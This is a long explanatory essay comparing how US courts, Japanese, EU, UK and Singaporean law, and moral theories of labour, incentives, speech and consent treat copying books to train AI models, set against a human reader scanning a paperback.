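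They did have an expert who briefly discussed reports that AI-written books were flooding Amazon. Meta's expert, meanwhile, had looked at book sales shortly after the company released Llama 3 and found no discernible effect. Against that evidence, the record before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California left several questions open:

- whether Llama, as opposed to some other model, could write such books, or soon would;
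- whether those books competed with a memoir by Sarah Silverman or a study of domestic violence;
- how many sales the plaintiffs' books would lose;
- how much of the loss resulted from training on copyrighted books.

Fair use is a defence, so Meta had to show that its copying was fair. Chhabria admitted that Meta had not ruled out future harm, but once it had produced evidence, speculation was not enough to send the case to a jury. He conceded that his finding of no significant market harm might be "in significant tension with reality".

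The ruling binds only the thirteen authors. Chhabria wrote that it did not make Meta's training lawful in general and showed only that "these plaintiffs made the wrong arguments". The dilution theory he supported did not decide the outcome, so no court has to follow it, but it describes in detail how a future plaintiff might win.

### Whether readers prefer the machine

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), a study by two computer scientists and a copyright scholar, provides some of the missing evidence. It compared ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with writers who had a Master of Fine Arts (MFA), the usual graduate degree in creative writing. The models and the writers got the same instructions, which were to write a passage of up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 well-known authors, such as Margaret Atwood or Salman Rushdie.

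Readers then compared one human and one AI passage, without knowing which was which, and chose the better piece of writing and the one closer to the author's style. The readers were 28 MFA-trained writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated members of the public. They made 10,920 judgments in total.

In a second round, the researchers fine-tuned a separate version of ChatGPT for each of 30 authors, which means they trained the existing model further on that author's complete works. The table gives the chance that a reader would choose the AI passage. The figures for ordinary prompting are converted from the study's odds ratios.

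| | Ordinary prompting | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| MFA-trained readers, style | 29% | 74% |
| MFA-trained readers, quality | 27% | 58% |
| General readers, style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers, quality | 57% | 70% |

Before fine-tuning, the trained readers clearly preferred their fellow writers' prose, while the public slightly preferred the machine's. Afterwards, both groups preferred the machine's. Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning worked by removing the habits that make AI writing recognisable, especially clichés. A leading detection program identified 97 per cent of the AI passages produced before fine-tuning and 3 per cent of those produced after it. Authors with a larger body of work were no easier to imitate.

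Fine-tuning a model on an author's work and generating a novel's worth of raw text cost between $25 and $276, with a median of $81. The median is about 0.3 per cent of what the writers in the study would charge for a 100,000-word manuscript, which implies a fee of around $27,000. This comparison understates the cost of producing a novel with a model, because it leaves out the work of making the raw text publishable.

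The study is good evidence that readers can like a model's prose as much as an expert's, or more, but it is weaker evidence about lost sales. A 450-word passage doesn't have to sustain a plot, and nobody in the study had to buy anything. Members of the public also agreed very little with one another, so an average preference may hide widely different tastes. But the models date from 2024 and their makers have since replaced them, so the results probably understate what a publisher could do now.

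The study also doesn't test the kind of training that Anthropic and Meta did. Fine-tuning a model on everything one author wrote is much more targeted than adding one of the author's novels to trillions of tokens. Before fine-tuning, all three models had presumably learned from many copyrighted books, yet trained readers still preferred the human writers' work by a wide margin. The results are therefore most damaging to a company that fine-tunes a model on one author to sell imitations. Chhabria noted in a footnote that training a model designed to produce competing works could be less transformative than training a general-purpose one.

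Answering two of his questions, about which books compete and how many sales they lose, requires figures from the book trade. Chakrabarty and colleagues mention that AI-written books have gained popularity on Amazon's Kindle store. But someone who reads a popular AI romance might otherwise have read a human author's book, read another AI romance or watched television. An author would have to show something like sales of human-written romances falling relative to memoirs after capable models appeared, and then separate the effect of training on copyrighted books from everything else that affected sales in those years.

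### Where the Meta case stands

The thirteen authors' training claim is over at trial level, but the case continues. Meta downloaded its pirated books with BitTorrent, where people who download a file usually also upload pieces of it to others. The authors say Meta distributed their books this way. Van der Sar reports in *Rightsholders Can't Use OpenAI and Anthropic to Dismantle Meta's Seeding Defense* that Meta calls any uploading "part-and-parcel" of a fair use. In March 2026, the court scheduled the hearing on these claims for 25 February 2027, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Kadrey v. Meta gets scheduling order* (2026).

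In June 2026 the authors asked for permission to appeal early against the 2025 ruling, on Meta's downloading from pirate libraries but not on dilution (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Kadrey asks Judge Chhabria to certify for interlocutory appeal to 9th Circuit*, 2026). On 8 July Chhabria told them to wait until the issue could be appealed with other cases in a "tidy package", according to Law360's *Kadrey et al v. Meta Platforms, Inc*. In August 2025 Alsup had turned down a similar request from Anthropic, which then settled (Mondaq, *District Court Refuses to Certify Fair Use Decision for Early Appellate Review*). So the Ninth Circuit has not decided which judge is right.

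Chhabria may get another chance to apply his theory first, because he has several related cases against Meta. PayAuthors' *Judge Chhabria finds the Hobbs, Older and Sheard author suits against Meta* (2026) reports that he took on a suit by the publisher Elsevier on 22 October and three more by authors six days later. Another suit, by the owner of *Entrepreneur* magazine, has a trial date of 24 May 2027, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Chhabria sets scheduling order and May 24, 2027 trial date* (2026). Magazine articles were among his examples of works that a model could easily displace. Lawyers in all these cases have his list of the evidence that was missing last time.

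### Whether lost licence fees count

Authors also say that training costs them money directly, because AI companies buy licences for some texts but took theirs for nothing. The Copyright Alliance cites public deals between OpenAI and the Associated Press, between Amazon and the New York Times, and between Princeton University Press and a licensing firm called Cashmere. Meta discussed spending up to $100 million on licences for books. It found that publishers mostly did not hold the necessary rights, and gave up after confirming that a pirate library already contained most of what certain publishers could have licensed.

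Defenders object that counting these fees is circular. Suppose the novel's publisher would charge $50 to let a company train on it, and the company trains without paying. The author has lost a share of that $50 only if the company needed a licence, which is what the court has to decide. If these fees counted, copyright owners would win the fourth factor every time. A publisher could, for example, announce a fee for quoting the novel in a review, then say that every critic who didn't pay had damaged its market.

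A court also reasons in a circle if it ignores the $50 fee because training needs no licence, since that is the question it has to decide. Judges usually avoid this by considering the first fair-use factor, the purpose of the use, before the fourth, its effect on the market. If a use is transformative, they disregard the lost fee. If it repeats the work's ordinary purpose, they may count it. In *Texaco*, the appeals court counted lost fees because publishers already sold licences for photocopying articles and the scientists used the articles just as subscribers would.

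Neither Alsup nor Chhabria counted the loss of a market for training licences against the AI companies. Alsup assumed that such a market could develop, but held that the Copyright Act does not entitle authors to it. Chhabria called its existence irrelevant. Judge Bibas had counted a possible market for training data against Ross Intelligence, but he did not think Ross's use was transformative, so his ruling is consistent with theirs.

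Sag adds that a company may buy a licence to get convenient access to paywalled material, such as a newspaper's archive, or to avoid a lawsuit, rather than to get permission to train. Anthropic's settlement does not show what a licence would cost either, because the company was paying for piracy. But these points do not account for every deal, and companies have less reason to buy licences while they expect courts to let them train without paying.

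Meta warned that having to pay for books would stop the development of LLMs. Chhabria called this "nonsense". He reasoned that if books are as valuable for training as Meta says, developers will find a way to pay for them, and publishers will obtain the rights they now lack. This prediction is consistent with his refusal to count lost licence fees as a harm. On his theory, an author wins because machine-written books take sales from human-written ones, and the licence fee is a result of that ruling rather than a reason for it.

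### A human reader under the same rules

The table shows what each of these positions implies for the aspiring novelist, first as someone who buys and reads the paperback and then as someone who scans it to study on a tablet. In both cases the novelist goes on to publish competing thrillers without copying any wording.

| Rule | The novelist only reads | The novelist scans the book first |
|---|---|---|
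| Alsup: competition from new, non-infringing works does not count | Owes nothing | The later thrillers do not count against the scan |
| Chhabria: dilution counts if it results from copying | Owes nothing, however many thrillers follow | Dilution counts in principle, but one person's books rarely matter |
| Authors: lost licence fees count if a real market exists | Owes nothing, because reading needs no licence | Might owe the price of an e-book or a copying licence |
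| Defenders: fees for a transformative use do not count | Owes nothing | Owes nothing if the scan is transformative |

All four rules permit ordinary reading, so the ordinary reader's freedom doesn't show which rule is right. The rules differ only once somebody makes a copy, and the authors' position on fees then restricts people the most. It could count a private scan as a lost sale simply because the publisher also sells an e-book. Chhabria's rule restricts almost no one, because it depends on a volume of writing that no person can produce unaided.

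A person using a model can publish at that scale too. Suppose the novelist stops writing and uses a chatbot to publish 200 thrillers a year. If none of them copies anyone's wording, the novelist infringes nothing under either judge's approach, even though the novelist is the one flooding the market. On Chhabria's theory, the company is responsible for the sales other authors lose, because it copied books to train the model.

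## How other legal systems decide without comparing models to readers

US judges decide case by case whether training is fair use, so a comparison with readers can influence the result. Several other legal systems have statutes on copying for computer analysis, which courts can apply without deciding whether a model learns as a person does. Japan passed the first in 2009, as Ueno recounts in *'General Understanding' on AI and Copyright in Japan*. The United Kingdom followed in 2014, the European Union in 2019 and Singapore in 2021.

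Lawyers call this kind of analysis text and data mining (TDM). A typical early use was searching thousands of medical papers for a drug's side effects. Most of these statutes predate chatbots like ChatGPT, and lawyers have argued, especially in Europe, about whether they cover training an LLM.

### Japan: copying without enjoyment

Japanese law counts loading a work into a computer as reproduction, even if the file never leaves the company, so training needs an exception. Article 30-4 of the *Copyright Act* (1970), in Japanese Law Translation's English version, provides one. It lets people use a work in any way necessary if their purpose is not to "enjoy the thoughts or sentiments expressed in that work" or to let someone else enjoy them. Its examples include statistical analysis of a large number of works and computer processing in which nobody perceives what the work expresses.

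To "enjoy" a work here means to view it to satisfy an intellectual or mental desire, according to AIPPI's *Generative AI Development & Copyright Protection*. The aspiring novelist enjoys the paperback in this sense, even when studying it for technique, but the engineers who turn it into tokens do not. WIPR's *Is Japan Still A Machine Learning Paradise* gives another example of use without enjoyment, in which someone feeds a painting into an algorithm as a set of colour values.

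Japan therefore allows training, as AI companies want, but for the opposite reason to the one their American defenders give. Those defenders argue that training should be free because it resembles reading, whereas Article 30-4 allows it because nobody reads the copy. Showing that a model appreciates novels would not help a company in a Japanese court, since the test concerns people's purposes. The closest American equivalent is Sag's theory of non-expressive use.

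The test also avoids much of Sobel's objection that companies want books for their prose. Anthropic's customers may enjoy what Claude writes, but they are not enjoying the novel unless Claude reproduces its expression.

#### Limits in the official guidance

In March 2024 a Japanese government subcommittee published its *General Understanding on AI and Copyright*, which does not bind courts. Ueno, a member of the subcommittee, explains that a company loses the exception if it also has a purpose of enjoyment, for instance if it trains an existing model further on certain works to make it output their original expression. AXIES, a university consortium, lists "intentional overtraining" among the uses the exception does not cover. A company that trained on the $6 novel until its chatbot could recite the chapters would need permission.

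The guidance treats accidental memorisation differently, taking similar output as evidence that a developer intended to reproduce works only if it occurs "remarkably frequently". An earlier draft lacked the word "remarkably", and Ueno objected that companies might feel obliged to prevent all frequent matches to keep the exception. Under the final wording, a model's ability to reproduce one famous book would not by itself show that its developer had intended this.

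Article 30-4 also excludes uses that would "unreasonably prejudice the interests of the copyright owner". Everyone on the subcommittee agreed that this covers copying a database sold specifically for data analysis. They disagreed about a model trained only on one creator's works and then used to flood the market with imitations of the creator's style. Most members thought lost demand didn't count as unreasonable prejudice if the new works shared no original expression with the old ones, but a minority thought it could. Alsup and Chhabria disagreed in a similar way. Ueno sides with the majority, because copyright does not protect style and a wider rule might discourage developers from building specialised models.

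Unlike the European rules, Article 30-4 has no opt-out for authors and does not require the company to have lawful access to the work. Using a pirated file would not by itself take training outside the exception.

#### Readers who scan, and people who forget

Article 30 of the Japanese statute lets people copy works for personal or family use if they make the copies themselves. Cutting up and scanning one's own books is common in Japan, where it is called *jisui* ("cooking for oneself"). When businesses began doing it for customers, several well-known authors sued. In 2014 the Intellectual Property High Court ruled that the business was making the copies, so the private use exception did not apply. A person therefore may not pay a service to scan a book under that exception, but a company training a model can probably use a contractor, because Article 30-4 depends on the purpose of the copying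 and not on who does it.

Japanese lawyers do compare models with people when judging output, and they treat models more strictly. A new work infringes only if it is similar to an earlier one and its creator depended on it. Ueno notes that a person who has completely forgotten a work may not have depended on it, so George Harrison might have had a better defence under Japanese law. But under the guidance, a model's training on the work generally creates a presumption of dependence, even if the user had never heard of the work. The presumption may not apply if technical safeguards prevent the model from producing the work's expression.

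### The European Union: mining unless the author objects

Companies in the EU cannot rely on a general defence like fair use and need a specific exception (Verfassungsblog, 2025). The 2019 copyright directive has two for text and data mining. Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural institutions such as libraries mine works for scientific research, even if the author objects. Article 4 lets anyone, including companies, mine works unless the rightholder opts out. Both require lawful access to the work.

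The directive defines mining as automated analysis of text and data "in digital form in order to generate information", including patterns, trends and correlations. A printed book is not in digital form, but Article 4 covers copies made "for the purposes of" mining, which plausibly include scans. Germany's version of the rule refers to "digital or digitised works", which removes most of the doubt.

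Under Article 4, a company may keep its copies only for as long as mining requires, so Anthropic's permanent library of scans would be hard to justify. Alsup allowed the library because each file replaced a printed book, but Article 4 has no equivalent of that reason.

#### Like Company v. Google

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, has not yet ruled on whether Article 4 covers training. The Hungarian publisher Like Company sued Google over its Gemini chatbot's use of news articles, and a Budapest court referred four questions in the case to the Court of Justice. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the court, delivered his opinion on 3 November 2026. The judges have begun deliberating and do not have to follow his opinion.

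Szpunar thinks the court should decline to answer the two questions on training. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he found no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. The publisher had also relied on a special right over online uses of press publications, and he does not consider training an online use. He still gave his view that Article 4 generally permits training on protected works.

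Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, accepts that training involves reproduction. Bonadio (2026), in *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, had argued that training itself is not reproduction, because a model encodes statistical patterns and does not fix the author's expression, but that Article 4 would cover it anyway. Under Szpunar's approach, the company needs the Article 4 exception. He also concludes that training passes the three-step test, a treaty rule that limits exceptions to special cases that neither conflict with a work's normal exploitation nor unreasonably harm its owner. But he warns that on hypothetical questions he will sometimes give "a provisional view only".

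Cornelißen (*EuGH-Gutachten*, 2026) reports that Szpunar reads lawful access as excluding obviously illegal sources such as pirate sites. That reading would exclude Anthropic's downloads from LibGen but should allow a second-hand paperback.

Italy legislated in September 2025 without waiting for the court. According to Euroconsumers (2026), its law expressly applies the mining exceptions to generative AI, again on condition of lawful access. In Germany, the Munich judges who ruled against OpenAI over song lyrics treated memorisation as going beyond mining, so a company may still be liable for what its model retains.

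#### Reserving rights in a printed book

Article 4 no longer applies once a rightholder has "expressly reserved" the use "in an appropriate manner". For works on the web, the reservation must be machine-readable. Szpunar accepts robots.txt, a file listing which parts of a website automated programs may collect. He thinks written terms of use could also be enough if current programs can reliably interpret them.

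German courts have disagreed about whether a reservation of rights written in ordinary language counts as machine-readable. A photographer sued LAION, a non-profit that had downloaded one of his pictures while building a dataset for AI training. The first court suggested that a written reservation might qualify if technology could detect it. The appeal court required a reservation that machines can interpret, and held that the photographer had not shown his met this standard in 2021, according to Hannes Snellman's *Text and data mining for AI training*. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes the wider dispute as a choice "between communication and code".

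A printed book cannot include a robots.txt file, but the directive's introductory notes allow other methods for works that are not online, including contracts and unilateral declarations. A contract is little use against a company that buys books second-hand, because the company has no agreement with the publisher. A declaration on the copyright page is more practical, and Penguin Random House began adding one to its books in 2024.

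That does not help with older printings, because nobody could have reserved rights against this exception before it existed. Many copyright pages do forbid storing the book in a "retrieval system", but courts have not settled whether such general wording is express enough. Most of the pre-2022 books that AI companies have reason to prefer lack a specific reservation.

A publisher could announce on its website that it reserves the rights in everything it has published. Article 4 refers to reserving the use of works, not of individual copies, so a later declaration might cover a paperback printed in 1995. But a contractor with a pallet of used books would have to know about the declaration. A public register organised by ISBN would solve much of this problem, since buyers such as Amazon already scan barcodes.

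Even if the publisher clearly reserves its rights, it may never find out whether a company respected the reservation. Szpunar points rightholders to the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. The summary does not have to list every work, so it may not mention the $6 novel.

The opt-out gives authors a power over companies that they have never had over readers. A novelist who writes "no text and data mining" on the copyright page has a good chance of enforcing it, but a notice forbidding aspiring novelists to read the book would have no effect.

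#### Private copying

The directive's mining exceptions do not cover scanning a book to read it, but a 2001 directive allows member states to permit copies made by a natural person (a human being, not a company) for private use and for ends that are "neither directly nor indirectly commercial". Anthropic could not have used this exception, however closely its model resembled a reader. Even the aspiring novelist might not meet the last condition if the scan were mainly research for a thriller to sell.

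States that permit private copying must ensure that rightholders receive fair compensation, and most do so through levies on blank media and copying devices. The 2019 directive provides no compensation for mining. Authors may therefore receive a little money when people copy at home but nothing when a company trains on their books, unless they opt out and negotiate a licence.

Germany restricts individuals further. Its private copying rule generally requires permission to copy substantially all of a book, unless the person copies it by hand or the book has been out of print for at least two years. If Szpunar is right about Article 4, a company in Germany may scan an entire novel to train a commercial model, while a person who owns the same paperback may not scan it to read on a tablet.

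Here, legislation produces the result that troubled Grimmelmann in the US cases. If the law mainly protects sales of reading copies, that result makes sense, because the novelist's scan could replace an e-book and the company's tokens could not. It makes less sense if the law aims to protect learning.

### The United Kingdom: research only

The UK's text and data mining exception, section 29A of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, applies to anyone with lawful access to a work, but only for non-commercial research. Publishers cannot override the exception by contract. A company training a commercial model in the UK needs a licence, even if it bought the book.

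For nine and a half months from 1 October 2014, section 28B also let individuals in Britain copy works they owned, including into other formats, for private, non-commercial use. The aspiring novelist could therefore have scanned the paperback. Anyone who then passed on the original had to destroy the copies.

The government had given authors and musicians no compensation because it believed sellers already included the value of private copying in their prices, so any harm would be minimal. Organisations representing songwriters and musicians challenged the decision in court. In June 2015 Mr Justice Green found that the evidence did not support the government's conclusion, and in July he quashed the exception. No government has replaced it, and scanning a whole book to read it is again unlawful without permission.

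The remaining rules have an odd result for human readers. The novelist may scan the paperback for a non-commercial study of how often the narrator uses the word "honestly", because section 29A of the UK's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act covers computer analysis. The novelist would infringe copyright by using the same file to read the novel.

In December 2024 the UK government proposed a commercial mining exception with an opt-out, much like Article 4. Authors and musicians campaigned against it, and only about 3 per cent of people who answered the consultation's online survey supported it. In March 2026 the government said it no longer had a preferred option, and no commercial exception seems to have become law since. The Getty case did not settle whether training infringes copyright, because Getty dropped that claim for lack of evidence that the training took place in the UK.

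### Singapore: analysis and nothing else

Singapore's Copyright Act 2021 permits copying for "computational data analysis", whether commercial or not. Section 243 defines this to include using a work as an example of a type of information to improve how a computer program handles that type. The statute gives the example of training a program to recognise images. This definition describes machine learning more directly than the European one and does not compare it to reading.

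Section 244 requires the company to have lawful access to the material it copies, which it would not have if, for example, it bypassed a paywall. The company generally cannot work from a copy it knows to be infringing. Rightholders cannot opt out, and a contract term that forbids the analysis has no effect.

Buying a used paperback satisfies the access condition, but the company may use its scan only for analysis or to prepare for analysis. Letting staff read the scanned novel would break this limit on use, and keeping the scan in a permanent library for purposes the company had not yet decided on might break it too. The company may share the file only to verify its results or for collaborative research, so five companies that split the cost of one paperback could not share the scan among themselves except for those purposes.

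A person who wants to read a scanned novel cannot use this exception, because reading is not computational analysis. Singapore also has an open-ended fair use defence, modelled on the American one. Someone who scans their own book for private use has a reasonable but uncertain chance of qualifying for it.

### The same paperback in each system

The table covers cases where both buyers own the paperback, neither passes the file to anyone else, and all the copying takes place in the country concerned.

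| Legal system | May the novelist scan it to read on a tablet? | May the company scan it and train a commercial model? |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Yes, if the novelist does the scanning | Yes, unless it also aims to reproduce the novel's expression or unreasonably harms the owner's interests |
| EU | Depends on the country; in Germany, generally not if the book is in print | Yes, if the court follows Szpunar and the rightholder has not opted out |
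| UK | No | No, not without a licence |
| Singapore | Uncertain, because it depends on fair use | Yes, if it uses the scan only for analysis |

No legal system in the table decides the company's case by whether its model learns like a person. Japan and Singapore favour the company because of what it does with the copy, and the UK refuses it because its purpose is commercial. The EU lets the author decide.

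Where the copying happens matters more, because copyright law generally applies country by country. US law, not Japan's Article 30-4, applied to the scanning of Japanese books at Amazon's Las Vegas warehouse. A company can likewise avoid the UK's restrictions by shipping British novels to the United States and scanning them there.

The EU has tried to limit this kind of avoidance. Under the AI Act, a company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must have a policy for identifying and respecting opt-outs under Article 4 of the Copyright Directive. The Act's introductory notes, which are not binding on their own, say this duty should apply wherever the training took place. An opt-out printed in a European book could therefore affect a company that scans the book in the United States.

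## Whether a reader's moral freedom to learn extends to a company's model

German law may let a company copy a whole novel for training while forbidding the book's owner to scan it for reading. Even a clear law can be unfair, so this leaves open whether people have a moral freedom to learn from books, which any law ought to respect, and whether a company that trains a model shares that freedom.

Perault (2026) argues in *Preserving the Freedom to Learn in AI* that anyone who can get information legally may read it, analyse it and build on it. The document is a statement for Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm with money in AI companies. On the rightsholders' side, the Copyright Alliance's *Comparing AI Training to Human Learning Is Cartoonishly Absurd* makes the same objection about stored copies and scale as the Authors Guild. Which side is right depends on why people may learn freely.

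### Why people may learn freely from books

People form their opinions, tastes and skills partly by reading. If authors could forbid others to learn from their books, they would have some control over readers' minds. That is a strong reason to let people learn freely from books, but it applies only if the learner has a mind.

James McIntyre used freedom of thought to distinguish people from models in a 2026 paper, which Bozenhard (2026) discusses in *Inspirational Responsibility, Intellectual Property, and AI Training*. McIntyre argues that if authors had a right as strong as a patent, which let them forbid even learning from their work, a human learner's freedom of thought would usually outweigh it. A model has no moral status and therefore no freedom of thought, so the author could still forbid training. However, McIntyre doubts that authors have such a strong right.

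People might be free to learn from books because readers have a claim that outweighs the author's, or because the author has no claim over learning at all. Bracha (2024), in *The Work of Copyright in the Age of Machine Production*, takes the second view. He calls it "outlandish" to argue that someone infringes your copyright by learning to write novels from yours, even if their novel then competes with yours. If he is right, the company doesn't need to invoke freedom of thought, because the author has no claim over learning for that freedom to outweigh.

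The company could also appeal to its customers' freedom to learn. Someone who asks a chatbot how unreliable narrators work is developing their mind. But freedom of thought doesn't entitle people to free books. In *Copyright and the Training of Human Authors and Generative Machines*, Brauneis (2024) points out that human authors usually pay, directly or indirectly, for most of the works they learn from. The customers' freedom is therefore a good reason not to ban models, though a weaker one for letting companies use the books without paying.

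A ban on learning would also be impossible to enforce decently. Somebody would have to find out which books a novelist remembers and trace each technique in a new thriller to its source. Training poses no such problem, because the company has purchase records, scans and lists of what went into each data mix. The difficulty of enforcement therefore doesn't justify extending readers' freedom to the company, but it can't be the main reason readers have that freedom either. If a harmless headset recorded which books had influenced each sentence a novelist wrote and sent their authors a fraction of a cent, enforcement would be easy, but most people would still think the charge was wrong.

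Reciprocity explains why. The author of the $6 paperback learned from earlier thrillers, paying only for the books, and can hardly object when the next novelist does the same. Every writer benefits from this freedom as a reader before others use it to learn from that writer's work. A company gives something back too, since its customers write with the model and US law lets anyone reuse purely machine-written text. But several AI companies forbid customers to use a model's output to develop competing models, which denies others the freedom to learn that these companies claim for themselves.

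Bozenhard describes another part of the arrangement among writers, "inspirational responsibility", which means that people answer for how they use each other's work. Readers can praise James Joyce for what he made of Homer's *Odyssey*, blame a plagiarist, or ask a writer to explain a borrowing. Nobody can hold a model responsible in this way, and Bozenhard thinks this could justify restricting training without restricting human learning.

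This difference is real, but the freedom to learn probably doesn't depend on it. Small children can't be held responsible for what they take from picture books, yet they are as free to learn as anyone. The company can also be held responsible for its model, because its staff chose the books. Bozenhard replies that responsibility may then be spread across too many people, but this seems less of a problem when one company picks the books, trains the model and sells access to it. Bozenhard also leaves open what kind of property right would follow.

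The public benefit of spreading knowledge is the justification that most clearly covers the company, because it doesn't require the learner to have a mind. If a model helps millions of people write, translate or understand things, the public gains. The essayist gwern argues that under US copyright the only question about training is whether a rule speeds up or slows progress, not whether training is immoral.

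But a freedom that rests on public benefit is less secure than a reader's. People are free to read a book even if their reading it benefits nobody. The company's permission would last only as long as the benefits outweighed the harms, and it would not rule out a fee that left most of the benefits intact.

### Who is learning

Freedom of thought protects a particular learner, so it matters who learns when the company trains a model on the novel.

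| Description | Who would have the freedom to learn | What follows for the company |
|---|---|---|
| The model reads the novel | The model, if it has moral status | Little, because the freedom is not the company's |
| The company reads the novel through a tool | The people who use the tool | It has a reader's freedoms and a reader's limits |
| The company makes a product out of books | Nobody | It depends on whether authors own this use of their work |

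If the model is the reader, the company has to show that the model is someone who can have this freedom. *AI as artist* (2025) argues that moral rights in creative works require intentions and reasoning based on values, which current systems lack. That argument is about authors, but Brauneis makes a related one about readers. Authors publish for people who can be moved by a book, remember how it affected them and act on it, for instance by buying the author's next book or changing their mind about a public issue, and training involves none of this.

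Part of this argument would change if a model had interests of its own. McIntyre denies models freedom of thought because they lack moral status, so a model that had moral status could claim it. If it could also give reasons for its choices, it might meet Bozenhard's condition too. But the freedom would belong to the model and not to its owner, who would still have to buy or borrow the books, as parents do for their children.

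The second description fits a scholar who uses software to count how often narrators say "honestly" and so learns something new about the books. After training, no engineer knows how the paperback's author hid the lie. The company might reply that firms often have know-how that no single employee has, and that the weights are an example.

Even so, this description gives the company less freedom than it needs. Brauneis considers the proposal that people who learn with computers should have the same freedoms and restrictions as people who learn without them. They could buy second-hand books but could not copy whole works without permission. If the law instead counted every copy a computer needs as reading, all the other restrictions would disappear. Even a pirated file would be acceptable, because reading a pirated book does not infringe copyright.

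The model is best described as a product made from books. The company buys a novel as raw material and sells access to what it makes. That doesn't necessarily wrong the novelist. A restaurant that buys a $6 cookbook and sells the dishes owes its author nothing more, although it does have to pay for the flour. Whether the novel is more like the recipe or the flour depends on what an author owns.

### What an author owns

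#### Labour

John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that people own themselves, and therefore their labour and what they make by mixing it with things nobody owns. Goetze (2024), in *AI Art is Theft*, applies this to image generators. Artists own what they make from common materials such as language, ideas and stories. Goetze compares a developer who trains on their pictures without permission to someone who bakes a cake with grain stolen from a farmer, and who has no right to the cake despite the work of baking it.

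An obvious weakness of the comparison is that the farmer loses the grain but the author still has the novel. It may also prove too much, since novelists use other people's novels too. If using someone's creative labour without permission is theft, most literature is stolen. Goetze agrees that this conclusion would be unacceptable and looks for a difference between artists and developers.

Locke allowed people to take things from the common stock only if they left "enough, and as good" for others. Goetze admits that training doesn't use up any novels, so this condition doesn't apply directly. Goetze therefore extends it to the goods that the philosopher John Rawls thought a just society should distribute fairly, including income, opportunity and the social basis of self-respect. Goetze argues that image generators harm artists who were already badly off and benefit large technology companies,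 and that paying royalties would not fix this.

This is a serious complaint, but it is about displacement rather than taking. Suppose a company trained only on books whose authors had agreed, and its model wrote equally good thrillers at the same price. The author of the paperback would lose the same sales, even though the model wasn't trained on it. If that is still unjust, the injustice doesn't depend on the company copying the book.

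Locke's condition also limits what authors may claim. The legal scholar Lior Zemer draws on Locke's view that nobody is born with ideas, and describes authors as "sociable creatures" who form their ideas from a shared stock. An author who could stop others from learning narrative technique would deprive them of part of that stock. Bracha adds that authors may deserve a reward for their effort, but can't take credit for all the value that society later gets from a book. The labour theory plausibly supports some return for the author, but only weakly supports a share of everything anyone makes with the book's help.

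#### Incentives

On another view, authors have rights because books are expensive to write and cheap to copy. Crawford and Schultz (2024), in *The Work of Copyright Law in the Age of Generative AI*, observe that this theory is about encouraging people, and that algorithms have instructions and objectives but no incentives. Bracha takes the theory to mean that authors need enough control to recover the cost of writing, and that any further control keeps readers and later writers from using the work but makes no new books possible.

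Suppose the paperback's author needs to earn $13,500 for the book to be worth writing. The author earns $1.35 per new copy, so that takes 10,000 sales. If the book sells 12,000 copies, the author earns $16,200, and a training fee would add nothing to the incentive to write it. If machine-written thrillers reduce sales to 8,000, the author earns $10,800 and may not write another.

In the second case, the incentive theory gives a reason to help authors. Bracha still thinks copyright is the wrong tool, because competition from people who learned from a book has always been welcome, and machines learn in an equivalent way for this purpose. In *The AI-Copyright Trap*, Craig (2025) likewise warns that stronger copyright may satisfy a few powerful rightsholders and do little for writers. Opponents can reply that a theory about keeping authors at work shouldn't ignore a threat to that work just because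 the threat is new. The disagreement depends on facts about sales and on whether some other policy, such as public funding, would help authors more.

#### Speech

In 1785 Immanuel Kant argued that a book is its author's speech to the public, so a pirate publisher wrongs the author by making the author speak without permission. The legal philosopher Abraham Drassinower has developed a modern version of this argument. He treats a work as an act of addressing an audience rather than a thing someone owns, so copying is wrong when the copier repeats the author's speech to other people.

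Jessica Silbey (2025) reviewed one of Bracha's essays for Jotwell, a site where law professors recommend recent scholarship. In applying his view to AI, she explains that copies machines make for technical purposes are not addressed to anyone, and neither are private copies. On this view, making training copies of the novel, however many, would not wrong its author. Bracha gives the example of a lunar lander that prints a poem on the dark side of the moon, where nobody will ever see it. He thinks a copy that nobody reads matters no more to copyright than a book used as a doorstop.

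Like Sag's defence of non-expressive use, the theory stops protecting the company if the chatbot gives a customer a chapter of the novel. According to Silbey, it would also permit training copies that a company made by downloading millions of books without authorisation. Defenders of the reading comparison may not like this, since the comparison began with a reader who pays for a book. If only speech to an audience matters, the company wronged the author no more by downloading the novel than by buying it, although whoever ran the pirate site did wrong the author by supplying the novel to the public.

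Brauneis and Drassinower start from nearly the same idea, that works are meant for people, but reach opposite conclusions. Drassinower argues that a use with no audience falls outside the author's rights, while Brauneis argues that it falls outside the reader's freedom because nobody has read anything. Both could be correct, because if the company is not a reader, it loses one defence, but the author still needs a theory of why copying a book without anyone reading it is a wrong.

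### What authors agreed to

The lack of consent might be what makes training wrong. In *Why training AI can't be IP theft*, the blogger giovanh (2025) considers and rejects the objection that nobody expected this use when authors published their books, because the technology did not exist. Goetze makes the objection more precise with an idea from the ethics of privacy, that people share information with expectations about who may use it and for what. Someone who posts family news for friends has not agreed to let advertisers study it. Similarly, an artist who shares a picture expects other artists to learn from it but has not agreed to let companies train on it. On this view, artists don't need to ask each other for permission because custom already gives it, but no such custom exists for training, so developers have to ask.

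Many authors have since made their wishes clear. In *Precarity and Solidarity* (2024), a study of queer and disabled fiction writers, the participants all agreed that training on copyrighted creative work requires consent and payment. *Don't train your model on my novel* reports that a sizeable minority of recent novels carry a notice forbidding AI training, though the notices probably lack legal force.

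Authors have never controlled every unforeseen use of their work. They can't stop a critic from writing a hostile review or a scholar from arguing that their books are all the same. Brauneis gives two examples from the Ninth Circuit. That court let viewers record television programmes and skip the advertisements that paid for them, and it let websites embed photographs from the photographer's own site among material the photographer hadn't chosen. Brauneis does not think these cases help AI companies, because the viewers still saw the work and could remember who made it.

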